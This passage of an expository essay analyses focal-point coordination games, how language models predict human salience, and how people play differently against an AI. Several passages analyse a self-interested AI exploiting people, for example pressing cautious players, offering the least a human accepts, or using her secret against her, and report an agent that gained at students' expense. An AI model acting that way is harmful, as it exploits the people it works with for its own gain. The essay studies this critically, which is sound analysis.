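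Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), asked pairs of players to choose between options labelled X and Y. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, which gives a 64 per cent chance that two players match. The researchers then paid one player more for matching on X and the other more for matching on Y. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, the match rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. It was 46 per cent with payoffs of $6 and $5, and 47 per cent with $10 and $5.

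Players in the $5.10 game seem to have deferred to each other too often. Those who gained from X chose it less often than those who gained from Y. Sitzia and Zheng call this the "after you" effect. It can arise if each player expects the other to go for the extra ten cents and so chooses the other's favourite. When the difference in payoffs was larger, most players in both roles chose their own favourite, and they failed to coordinate because too few gave way.

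An AI could predict people in these games better than they predict each other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report the overall share who chose X and the match rate, and from these it is possible to estimate what people in each role chose. In the $5.10 game, 52 per cent chose X overall. If the two roles had equal numbers of players, and shares *x* and *y* of them chose X, then

*x* + *y* = 1.04

*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0.38

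The solution is about 0.27 for the players who gained from X and 0.77 for the others, so only about a quarter of people in either role chose their own favourite. The same calculation for the other two games gives the table below. In the table, the AI knows how people in each role usually choose but can't tell individuals apart. The AI gives way only when the share of people choosing their own favourite is above the threshold (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*).

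| Payoffs from a match | People who choose their own favourite | Threshold | Match rate, two people | Match rate, AI and human | Human's average with a person | Human's average with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 and $5 | about 25% | 50% | 38% | about 75% | $1.90 | $3.70 |
| $6 and $5 | about 64% | 55% | 46% | about 64% | $2.50 | $3.90 |
| $10 and $5 | about 62% | 67% | 47% | about 38% | $3.50 | $1.90 |

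In the first game, the AI takes the extra ten cents that people leave for it, and both sides do much better than two people would. In the second, the AI gives way and the human gets the larger share. In the third, the AI insists on the option it prefers, and the human loses about $1.60 on average while the AI gains about 25 cents. These rough estimates assume that people would play the same way with an AI. They suggest that the same AI with the same kind of knowledge could help people in one game and exploit them in another because the payoffs are further apart.

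Raising the stakes doesn't restore the focal point. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs at a tenth and at three times the original size. Higher stakes helped people coordinate on the salient label when both players got the same payoff, but didn't change the match rates when the payoffs differed.

Perhaps people coordinate badly because experiments draw attention to the conflict by showing everyone's payoffs. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 118 students, who played a version of the Bargaining Table with only two discs. Each student could claim one disc or both. Partners who claimed different discs each earned the value of their own, and partners whose claims overlapped earned nothing. In some games each player had a different disc nearer to them, while in others both discs lay halfway between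 the players. Every student played 30 games without learning the results, and one game counted for money.

The researchers varied what the players knew about the values of the discs. The match rates below, taken from the results section, show how often a student would have agreed with the other students who faced a compatible game. Where there are two figures, the first is for discs worth £10 and £11 and the second is for discs worth £5 and £16.

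| What the players knew | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Both discs worth £10 to both players | 80% | 48% |
| All values, with a conflict of interest | 58%, 52% | 47%, 47% |
| Only their own values | 52%, 51% | 48%, 47% |
| Neither player's values | 64%, 62% | 50%, 46% |

Hiding the other player's values didn't help, and may have made coordination slightly worse. A student's own values couldn't help her coordinate when her partner didn't know them, but she had trouble ignoring them. When the discs were worth £5 and £16, 82 per cent of students who claimed one disc took the one worth more to them. Hiding all the values helped, but the match rate stayed well below 80 per cent.

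People still tended to take the nearer disc when their interests openly conflicted. Among students who claimed one disc, 73 per cent took the nearer one when the values were £10 and £11, and 65 per cent did when they were £5 and £16. An AI that always left the nearer disc to the human would therefore agree with these students more often than they agreed with each other. The AI could still use this tendency, although it is weaker than in a pure coordination game.

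An AI that knew a student's private values could do better still, but it might not use them to coordinate with her. If both players wanted the £16 disc, the AI would get £5 by giving way and £16 by winning, so it would give way only if it was at least 16/21 ≈ 76 per cent sure that she would claim the disc. The reported shares imply that about 94 per cent of students claimed their better disc when it was the nearer one and about 70 per cent when it was the farther. A self-interested AI would therefore give way when the student's better disc was the nearer one, but claim it when it was the farther and clash with most students.

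People also coordinate well when the payoffs offer a compromise. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo and co-authors in which players had three options, paying 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9, and 69 per cent chose the equal option. An AI would get 0.69 × 9 ≈ 6.2 on average by choosing it too, and at most 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 by choosing anything else, so even a purely self-interested AI would adopt the human focal point. When the third option paid 9 and 8 instead, it was still the odd one out but no longer looked like a fair settlement, and only 5.6 per cent chose it.

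In a pure coordination game, the AI needs to predict what stands out to people, but in a mixed-motive game it also needs to predict whether they will insist on their own favourite, give way or look for a compromise. Even when its prediction is correct, a self-interested AI will act differently in different games. The table assumes that the AI predicts accurately and hasn't committed itself in advance, and compares the results with those of an ordinary human partner.

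| Type of game | What an accurate predictor does | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Matches the human's choice | Both |
| Mixed-motive game where only a match pays | Matches the human's choice, even at its own less favoured option | Usually both, with the larger share for a human who insists |
| Chicken | Yields to a bold human and presses a cautious one | Bold humans, or the AI at the expense of cautious ones |
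| Assurance game | Shows restraint if the human will | Both if she trusts the AI enough, otherwise neither |
| Trust game where the AI decides whether to trust | Trusts a human who will cooperate | Both |
| A single offer to accept or refuse | Offers the least the human will accept | Mostly the AI |
| Zero-sum game | Counters the human's choice | The AI, unless she chooses at random |
| Cooperation that depends on the human's privacy | Uses her secret against her | Neither, because she stays away |

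## How well AI systems predict what people find salient

An accurate predictor can meet the traveller at the clock or offer a buyer the least she will accept. There is less evidence than one might expect on whether today's AI systems predict people that well. Much of it comes from Aharon and colleagues, who ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of focal points in language models.

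Most of the results show how often models match each other. Adoption depends on how often a model matches a person, and that rate can be very different. For example, if ten models all choose the same obscure village as a meeting place, they coordinate perfectly with each other but fail to meet a person who chose Paris.

### Twenty-eight questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

The questions come from Bardsley and colleagues, who tested about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham using 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Under the "pick" instruction, participants simply chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what a randomly paired participant would choose. Under "coordinate", they tried to give the same answer as their partner.

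Aharon and colleagues asked the models the same questions and compared the models' answers with answers people had given years earlier. They ran no new experiments with people. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options.

The score is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 however long the list is. With five options, complete agreement scores 5, and dividing any score by 5 gives the probability of a match. The table shows the scores for people and for two families of models, Llama from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. The last two columns show the scores with a cultural prompt, an instruction to choose as someone from Amsterdam or Nottingham would.

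| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

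People hardly agree when they just pick an answer, but do much better when they try to match. The instruction affects the models' scores far less. In Nottingham, Llama models score 2.21 when they pick and 2.50 when they coordinate, so most of their agreement occurs even without an instruction to coordinate. They probably agree because they are similar models, not because they have found an answer that a partner would also find.

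People's scores also rise more from guessing to coordinating in Amsterdam (1.27 to 1.85) than in Nottingham (1.98 to 2.18). The Dutch participants seem to have changed their method when they had to match, while the English participants mostly seem to have chosen what they would have guessed anyway. Researchers still debate how people choose in these games. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests team reasoning against the simpler idea that each player best-responds to a partner who picks at random. An AI can learn people's answers to familiar questions without settling this debate, but the theories may predict different answers to an unfamiliar question.

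Agreement was lower when Aharon and colleagues mixed the answers of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The mixed group was still competitive with people in Amsterdam but clearly behind them in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues also report that people in Nottingham outperform even single families of models when guessing and coordinating. This is hard to reconcile with the scores above, where Llama scores higher than people and Qwen scores about the same.

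The seven models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and newer models have since overtaken them. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on these questions, but again measured agreement among the models, not matches with people.

### What the models chose instead

To find out why the models did worse in Nottingham, Aharon and colleagues sorted the answers by type of salience. An option could be the only one with some property, the only one without a property the others share, the central one or an extreme one. People in Nottingham used most of these types, but GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mostly chose central options. The sorting is open to question, because it isn't obvious which option is central in a list of prizes or of places in North America, and the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, to decide.

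More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often produced a long rationale and then chose the first option on the list. Models' stated reason was often that another language model would probably do the same. But the order of the options was random, so two models that both chose the first could easily give different answers.

Four of the Nottingham questions show how far apart people and models can be:

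| Options | People's favourite | What models tended to choose | What they chose with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different answers | Saturday night, after the cultural prompt |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Whichever came first | Ontario, after a hint to choose the odd one out |
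| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000, when guessing | Often 1979, the only prime number | Years that mattered in Nottingham, after the cultural prompt |
| Win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | Win money | Win chocolate | Win nothing, after a hint to choose the odd one out |

On the question about prizes, which is the most revealing, people who were trying to coordinate scored 4.33, meaning that two of them matched 87 per cent of the time. About 93 per cent must have said "win money", since 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87. The models scored 2.71 when coordinating and slightly more, 2.80, when only picking.

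Aharon and colleagues then gave the models the hint to choose an option entirely different from the others. The score for coordinating rose to 3.25, which they describe as a substantial improvement that approaches human performance. But the models had converged on "win nothing". A score of 3.25 means that two models matched 65 per cent of the time, so at least 77 per cent of their answers must have been the same. Even if all the rest were "win money", a model and a person would have matched at most

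0.77 × 0.07 + 0.23 × 0.93 ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent of the time. An AI that always said "win money" would have matched 93 per cent of the people.

The same thing happened with the question about states. After the hint, the models scored 2.86 when coordinating, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but the models settled on Ontario while people settled on Florida. The human score implies that at least 69 per cent of people chose Florida, so an AI that always said Ontario would match at most 31 per cent of them.

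### How often a model matches a person

For one result, Aharon and colleagues sampled 50 answers from people and 50 from GPT-oss-120B, then drew 50 from the two combined. They report how much the mixed group's score differs from the people's own score. This difference allows a rough estimate of the match rate but does not measure it directly.

Suppose that half the answers in the combined group come from people and half from the model. Two answers drawn at random are then both human a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. Let *H* be the score for two people, *A* the score for two answers from the model, *X* the score for a person and the model, and *P* the score for the combined group. Then

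*P* = ¼*H* + ¼*A* + ½*X*

*X* = 2*P* − ½*H* − ½*A*

In Nottingham, with the plain instruction to coordinate, *H* is 2.18 and the combined group scores 0.87 less, so *P* is 1.31. This gives

*X* = 2.62 − 1.09 − ½*A* = 1.53 − ½*A*

This result doesn't include the model's own score, but that score can't be much below 1, the score for random choice. So *X* is at most about 1.03. On this estimate, GPT-oss-120B matched people in Nottingham hardly more often than random guessing would have, and perhaps less often.

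The cultural prompt raises *P* to 1.69, and *X* becomes 2.29 − ½*A*, which is at most 1.79. On a five-option question, that maximum corresponds to a match rate of 36 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for two people. The true value of *X* is probably well below the maximum. If the model's answers matched each other about as often as the Llama and Qwen models' answers did under this prompt, *X* would again be close to 1.

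The best result for coordination came in Amsterdam with the hint to choose the odd one out, where the combined group scored 0.01 more than people alone. If the model's own score was similar to those of the Llama and Qwen models with the same hint, *X* was between 1.6 and 1.7, not far below the human score of 1.85. In Nottingham, the same hint gave the worst result, with the combined group scoring 1.04 less than people alone. *X* was therefore at most about 0.7 there, so a random guesser would have matched people more often than the model did.

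This fits the earlier examples of Mannheim and Paris, where Dutch participants seemed to look for the odd one out and English participants for the famous option. Advice that brings an AI's choices closer to one group's can move them further from the other's.

All these estimates are rough because the samples are small and the human sample may have scored differently from the full group.

### Whom the models were told to match

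The low estimates don't prove that the model is bad at predicting people, because most of the prompts didn't require it to. The plain instructions for guessing and coordinating, and the versions with hints about salience, described the model's partner as "another LLM" (large language model). If the model chose the first option because it predicted that another LLM would do the same, it was following those instructions.

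Only the cultural prompt named a human partner, someone from Amsterdam or Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues conclude that thinking about culture closes the gap with people in Nottingham, and the models' agreement scores do rise above the human ones. But the prompt changed both the partner and the advice, and either change could explain the result. The study didn't include a prompt that named a human partner without the city, which would have separated the two effects.

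The driverless car's designers would presumably tell its AI that passengers are human, so results from the plain instructions may underestimate how well a language model could do in that role. The cultural prompt is a fairer test, but even with it, the estimated match rate in Nottingham was lower than the human rate.

### The Bargaining Table

The study also returns to the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players silently assign each disc to one of their two squares. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B play against the recorded choices of the students in the original experiment. They also recalculated the earlier agents' scores, this time for both players. The figures below are average totals when the partner in the first column replaces the first player.

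| Partner | Partner's points | Student's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Mizrahi and colleagues' predicting agent | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss-120B played much like the cooperative program. The model and its student partner both did better than students did when paired with each other. The cooperative program, which only followed a fixed rule, and its student partner did better still. The model's knowledge of people therefore gave it no visible advantage over simply adopting the focal solution.

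The recalculated scores also show that the predicting agent gained at its partners' expense, which the original experiment had left open. Students averaged 16.0 points with the agent and 27.6 with another student. The agent scored about 12 points more than a student in the same role, and its partners lost about as much.

The language model GPT-oss-120B scored no higher when told to maximise its own payoff. It averaged 28.5 points across three levels of reasoning with the plain prompt, 27.3 when told to maximise its own payoff, and 29.1 when told to cooperate. If it could tell which discs students would give up, it should have earned more when told to try. The agent that Mizrahi and colleagues built could tell because it had a measure of each student's generosity, whereas the language model had only the board.

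The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same as the larger model with the plain prompt, but its partners averaged only 18.8 points, almost 9 fewer than with another student. Since the model gained so little from its partners' losses, this looks more like clumsy play by a weak predictor than deliberate exploitation.

### Missing hikers

Another experiment more closely resembles the problem of finding a passenger. For each of 65 real cases of missing hikers, Aharon and colleagues gave a language model a terrain map centred on the point from which the search was planned. The model had to predict where searchers found the hiker. The researchers compared a plain prompt with four others that drew the model's attention to how people move and which features of the terrain stand out.

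Over all 65 cases, the best of these four prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the hiker had ended up somewhere focal, such as a trail junction or a small isolated lake. GPT-5.5 classified 36 cases as focal, and in these the best prompt cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified only 19 as focal, and in these the error fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. In the remaining cases, prompts about salience usually made the predictions worse.

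An improvement of about 7 per cent is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. If the prompt made no real difference, a gain this large would occur by chance 0.5 per cent of the time in GPT-5.5's cases and 2.6 per cent of the time in Gemini's. But the researchers had tried four prompts, and a simple correction for this, multiplying by four, raises the figures to about 2 and 10 per cent.

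A rescue team also couldn't easily use the result. GPT-5.5 and Gemini needed the location where each hiker was found to classify it as focal or not, and a team with that information wouldn't need a prediction. Lost hikers also don't always try to be found at an obvious place. Some are injured or follow the ground downhill, so the model may fail to locate them even if it accurately predicts what stands out to people.

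### Models trained to predict people

General-purpose language models learn about human choices only indirectly, from text. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes a more direct approach. Its model, Centaur, is a language model further trained on records of more than 60,000 participants making over 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur can simulate a participant in any experiment that can be described in words.

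Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, it also generalised to experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an entirely new subject. Adoption needs this kind of generalisation because the AI will often meet people in situations that are new to it. Focal Point Learning generalised only to small changes in a game it had been trained on.

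But much of the evidence is about a different task. Experiments often record a long series of choices by the same person, and earlier choices help to predict later ones. The traveller at the station chooses once, and the AI may know nothing else about her. A model can predict well how people learn from rewards over a hundred rounds and still fail to predict that travellers will go to the clock.

One test of Centaur used a study directly relevant to one-sided prediction, in which people played four standard economic games and had to predict the choices of either another human or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. The participants predicted the human better. When Centaur simulated these participants, it also predicted humans better, with 64 per cent of its predictions correct, compared with 35 per cent for the artificial agent.

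This is good evidence that the human side of one-sided prediction is difficult, at least in those games. The result also suggests that an AI can reproduce the mistakes people make about machines. An AI needs this ability to guess where a traveller thinks a driverless car will go, because her belief may be wrong.

Whalen reports two reservations about Centaur in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. The training data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and Binz, one of the researchers, wants others in the field to validate the model independently.

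### Whose salience the AI has learnt

Even an excellent model of human salience describes only particular groups of people. Students who write from right to left favoured a corner of the grid that Schelling's respondents had ignored, and the odd-one-out hint that worked in Amsterdam failed in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmarks reflect specific groups at specific times, and that better scores after a cultural prompt show alignment with one population rather than with people in general.

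Telling a model where its partner comes from can also make it rely on a caricature of that partner. With the cultural prompt and a high level of reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. It chose red, the club's colour, from a list of colours. A participant in a Nottingham experiment may well not follow football, and even a supporter might reasonably doubt that her partner does.

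The human answers to the question about years are also hard to explain. Apart from 2000, people tended to choose 1981 and 1980, and Aharon and colleagues suggest that events in Nottingham made those years stand out. Some participants may instead have chosen the year they were born. If so, an AI would need their ages to predict their choices, and facts about the city would mislead it.

The driverless car has some advantages here because it serves one station at a time, can record where passengers wait, and may have information about the person who booked. An AI that meets a stranger only once has to rely on the population best represented in its training data, which is mainly Western for models trained like Centaur. People outside that population would be less likely to benefit from adoption.

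Aharon and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a population's sense of salience could also be used to manipulate people's choices, or could make those choices more uniform. A company that knows what stands out to a group of customers can use that knowledge to arrange its options, as in the earlier example of a reordered list.

### Sharing a focal point and predicting one

A model trained on human text does not necessarily find the same things salient as people do. The text contains plenty about Saturday nights, Florida and money, but a model can learn what people think about these options without favoring them when it makes its own choice.

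An AI shares a human focal point if it would choose that option without being asked to think about people, and predicts it if it can work out that people would choose it. The question about times of the week shows the difference. With the plain prompt, the models divided between two answers. When the prompt asked them to choose as people from Nottingham would, they chose Saturday night almost every time, with a coordination score of 4.74. The models already knew what people would choose, but that knowledge didn't determine their answers until the prompt called for it.

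Conversely, the fact that 1979 is prime can stand out to a model in a way that it doesn't to people. Most people don't know it, and few of those who do would expect a partner to choose 1979 for that reason, but a model has the fact readily available. Training on human text doesn't prevent this, since the text contains far more than any one person would think of when choosing a year.

An AI can adopt people's focal points if it can predict them, even if it doesn't find the same things salient. For example, it can send a car to the clock because it predicts that people will go there. Prediction can even work better than sharing people's sense of salience, since always choosing the most popular option usually matches people's choices more often than choosing each option as often as they do.

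However, predicting human choices only works if the AI knows its partner is human. If it thinks its partner is another language model, it may choose the first option on the list, as many models did in these experiments. An AI that shared human focal points would make the human choice in either case. This could matter in a rescue or an accident, where nobody has had time to explain who is involved.

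If the AI shared the human's sense of what is salient, she could also predict its choice by asking herself what she would choose, as with the humanlike AIs that Goldstein suggests. She would still need reason to believe that the AI shared it, and that belief would often have been wrong for the models in these experiments.

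## Whether people keep to their focal points when the partner is an AI

An AI can know exactly how people choose when they try to match each other and still fail to match a person who knows her partner is an AI. She may think an AI would choose differently from her, and switch to whatever she imagines it would pick. Other people will imagine something different, so their choices will be more spread out.

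### How second-guessing scatters people's choices

Suppose that 60 per cent of travellers who are meeting a friend wait under the station clock, 30 per cent wait at the taxi rank and 10 per cent wait at the loading bay. When they are meeting a driverless car, half of them choose as before. The other half ask themselves where a machine would go, and of these only 10 per cent choose the clock, while 35 per cent choose the taxi rank and 55 per cent the loading bay. The share of all travellers who wait under the clock is then

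0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

and the other two places get 32.5 per cent each. The clock is still the most popular place, so an AI with a perfect model of the population still sends the car there. It finds 35 per cent of the travellers, whereas it would have found 60 per cent if they had all chosen as they do with a friend.

Two friends, who don't second-guess each other, meet 46 per cent of the time. The traveller is therefore worse off with the AI than with a friend, even though the AI predicts the population's choices perfectly and its only goal is to meet her.

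| Travellers who second-guess the AI | Clock | Taxi rank | Loading bay | Best match rate for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| A quarter | 47.5% | 31.25% | 21.25% | 47.5% |
| Half | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| All | 10% | 35% | 55% | 55% |

The match rate recovers in the last row because the AI can send the car to the loading bay once most travellers have moved there. It falls when travellers are split between two ways of choosing. In this example, travellers do worse with the AI than with a friend when about 28 to 80 per cent of them second-guess it.

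An AI that could tell which travellers second-guess it would find (0.6 + 0.55)/2 = 57.5 per cent of all travellers, nearly as many as before. But it would need to know something about each traveller, such as where she waited last time.

### Five planets

These numbers are invented, and there is very little evidence about how far people really shift. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the only experiment so far in which people knowingly faced an AI in a pure focal-point game. Each player chose from Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn. Both received 5 units of experimental money if they chose the same planet and 2 if they didn't. Earth stands out because it is everybody's home planet and because it is in the middle of the list.

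The 2,905 online participants played this game and four others. In most versions of the experiment, they gave two answers in each situation, one in case their human partner decided and one in case ChatGPT decided in the partner's place. ChatGPT always acted for a real participant, who received the money. Nobody learnt any results between games.

| Decision | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
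|---|---|---|
| Chose Earth | 69% | 60% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Offered to the partner, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. All these differences are statistically significant.

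So people move away from their focal point, but by nine percentage points rather than the 25 in the station example. An AI that always chose Earth would have matched 60 per cent of the people who knew they were facing an AI. Two people who knew they were facing each other would both have chosen Earth 0.69² ≈ 48 per cent of the time. Matches on the other planets add between 2 and 10 points, depending on how the remaining choices were spread, for a total of 50 to 57 per cent. The participants would therefore have matched more often with an AI that adopted their focal point, even knowing it was an AI, than with another person.

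The true figure for two people is probably near 50 per cent. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) calculated what people would have earned if their answers had been matched with each other. Pairs of answers meant for an AI earned 8.7 per cent less than pairs meant for a human. This is close to the loss one would expect if the people who avoided Earth spread themselves evenly over the other four planets, so they don't seem to have shared an idea of which planet a machine would choose.

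ChatGPT was a poor partner in this game simply because it rarely chose Earth. The researchers had told it to pretend to be a person, so the instructions didn't steer it towards matching other machines. They used a version from January 2023, and newer models may do better. *GT-HarmBench*, a 2026 collection of AI safety tests, prints Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning in a game with two options, Alpha and Beta. The model looks for a focal point and chooses Alpha because it comes first. That choice is sensible, but one example can't show how often such a model would match people.

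The design may also exaggerate how much people shift. Asking someone for one answer if her partner is human and another if it is ChatGPT may suggest that the answers should differ, a hint that a traveller waiting for a car doesn't get.

Distrust did more harm in the stag hunt. Two players who cooperated got 8 each, and two who didn't got 4 each. A player who cooperated alone got 1, and the other player got 5. Cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate, the same threshold as in Goldstein's example of limited war. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30 per cent who didn't cooperate with it got 5 when they could have had 8. If an AI had predicted their distrust and given its best response, which was not to cooperate either, they would have got 4.

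By contrast, people who were unsure whether an AI would decide seemed to play as they would with a person. In two versions of the experiment, partners could secretly hand their decisions to ChatGPT, and participants gave one answer without knowing who would decide. In every game, their choices resembled those of people with a human partner. Yet they said they expected others to use ChatGPT, and participants did delegate 41 per cent of these decisions.

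### What people expect a machine to do

A traveller who has no idea what the AI will do risks nothing by staying at the clock, so she has a reason to leave only if she expects the car to be somewhere else. People's beliefs about machines therefore matter as much as their uncertainty.

Many people believe that machines are more rational than humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a number-guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. If guesses average 50, the best guess is about 33, but if everyone works that out, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. This game doesn't test focal points, because players try to undercut each other rather than use salience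 to agree on one of several equally good options.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said that a model could reason its way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize.

Both models actually chose 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their result, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. In a pure coordination game, an equally wrong belief about the partner could keep a player from matching the partner's choice.

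The evidence for the shift is weaker than it looks from the averages. Every student played against people before playing against the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the game against people was the very first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. Barak and Costa-Gomes also found that 36 per cent of strong strategic reasoners chose 0 against the models, compared with 10 per cent of the other students. But a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and their paper gives the number of strong reasoners as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

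If strong reasoners do think harder when their partner is a machine, adoption could suffer, because they can't work out by reasoning alone which planet a perfectly rational partner would choose.

Other evidence suggests that most people don't get that far. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy, then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations. Participants earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Each participant also tended to expect the AI to choose what they had chosen.

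He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula. A person expects the AI to choose

*ρ* × (her own choice) + (1 − *ρ*) × (the average human choice) + *r* × *b*

where *b* is the gap between the AI's real choice and the average human one. The number *ρ* measures how far she projects her own preferences onto the AI, and *r* measures how much of the gap she anticipates. Someone with accurate beliefs has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose that people give away 40 out of 100 on average, the AI gives away 60, and a particular person would give 20. If her *ρ* is 0.5 and her *r* is 0.25, she expects the AI to give 10 + 20 + 5 = 35, far below the true figure.

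This mistake helps an AI that adopts human focal points. A traveller who expects the AI to choose as people do goes to the clock, and the AI predicts this and sends the car there. Adopting human focal points closes the gap *b*, so it no longer matters that people fail to anticipate that gap. Projection causes trouble only for people with unusual tastes, such as someone who always waits at the loading bay and assumes that the AI will choose it too.

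This result is limited evidence because the choices mostly concerned preferences rather than what stands out, and because a chatbot that chooses for a human user may seem more likely to choose like a human. But in the planets game ChatGPT also acted for a person, and some people still moved away from Earth. The two findings are consistent if most people expect the AI to choose as they would and a minority expect it to choose differently. In the planets game, 60 per cent still chose Earth when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding.

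Another result from the planets experiment suggests the same thing. Dvorak and colleagues showed other people pairs of decisions, one from a human and one from ChatGPT, and paid them for identifying ChatGPT's. In the planets game, they were right less than half the time. People usually chose Earth and ChatGPT rarely did, so these raters must often have mistaken Earth for ChatGPT's choice.

People can also share expectations about how a machine should behave. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate 11 ways of splitting £10, chosen either by a person or by a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus if a rating matched the one most others had given. This was a kind of focal-point game, but participants had to match other people's opinions of the machine rather than the machine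 itself. They rated the model's splits as less appropriate than a person's, but the most common answer didn't change.

### Whether people can learn to predict an AI

Experiments largely support the assumption that ordinary users can't predict an AI. A study by He and colleagues found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o's. Participants who had used AI more were no better at predicting it.

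People also misjudge what an AI can do from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging whether a language model would answer a question correctly after seeing it get another one right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways that didn't match how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people trusted them with. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

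These experiments are about what an AI can do, whereas the traveller needs to know what it will choose. They still cast doubt on how much a record of good behaviour can reassure people, because people may generalise from it to the wrong cases.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts the decisions of highly capable language models in three domains, accounting for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. More capable models were also easier to predict in a new setting. An observer with enough data and the right tools can therefore predict an AI quite well. Prediction seems to be one-sided because the traveller lacks both, not because AIs are inherently unpredictable.

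A traveller who takes the same car every week could perhaps learn to predict where it goes, because she sees its choice each time. In the planets experiment, people who had used ChatGPT before lost as much as people who hadn't, but using a chatbot to write emails doesn't show people which planet it would name.

Suppose she gives equal odds to two possibilities. Either the car goes where people usually wait, in which case it will be at the clock 90 per cent of the time, or it picks one of nine exits at random. If she finds it at the clock once, the probability of the first rises to

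0.9/(0.9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.89

and after a second success it is above 98 per cent. A few trips should be enough if the AI's policy is steady and she starts by going to the clock. But if she begins at the loading bay and the AI predicts that about her, the car will meet her there, and she will conclude that cars prefer loading bays. A perfect predictor confirms whatever its partner already believes.

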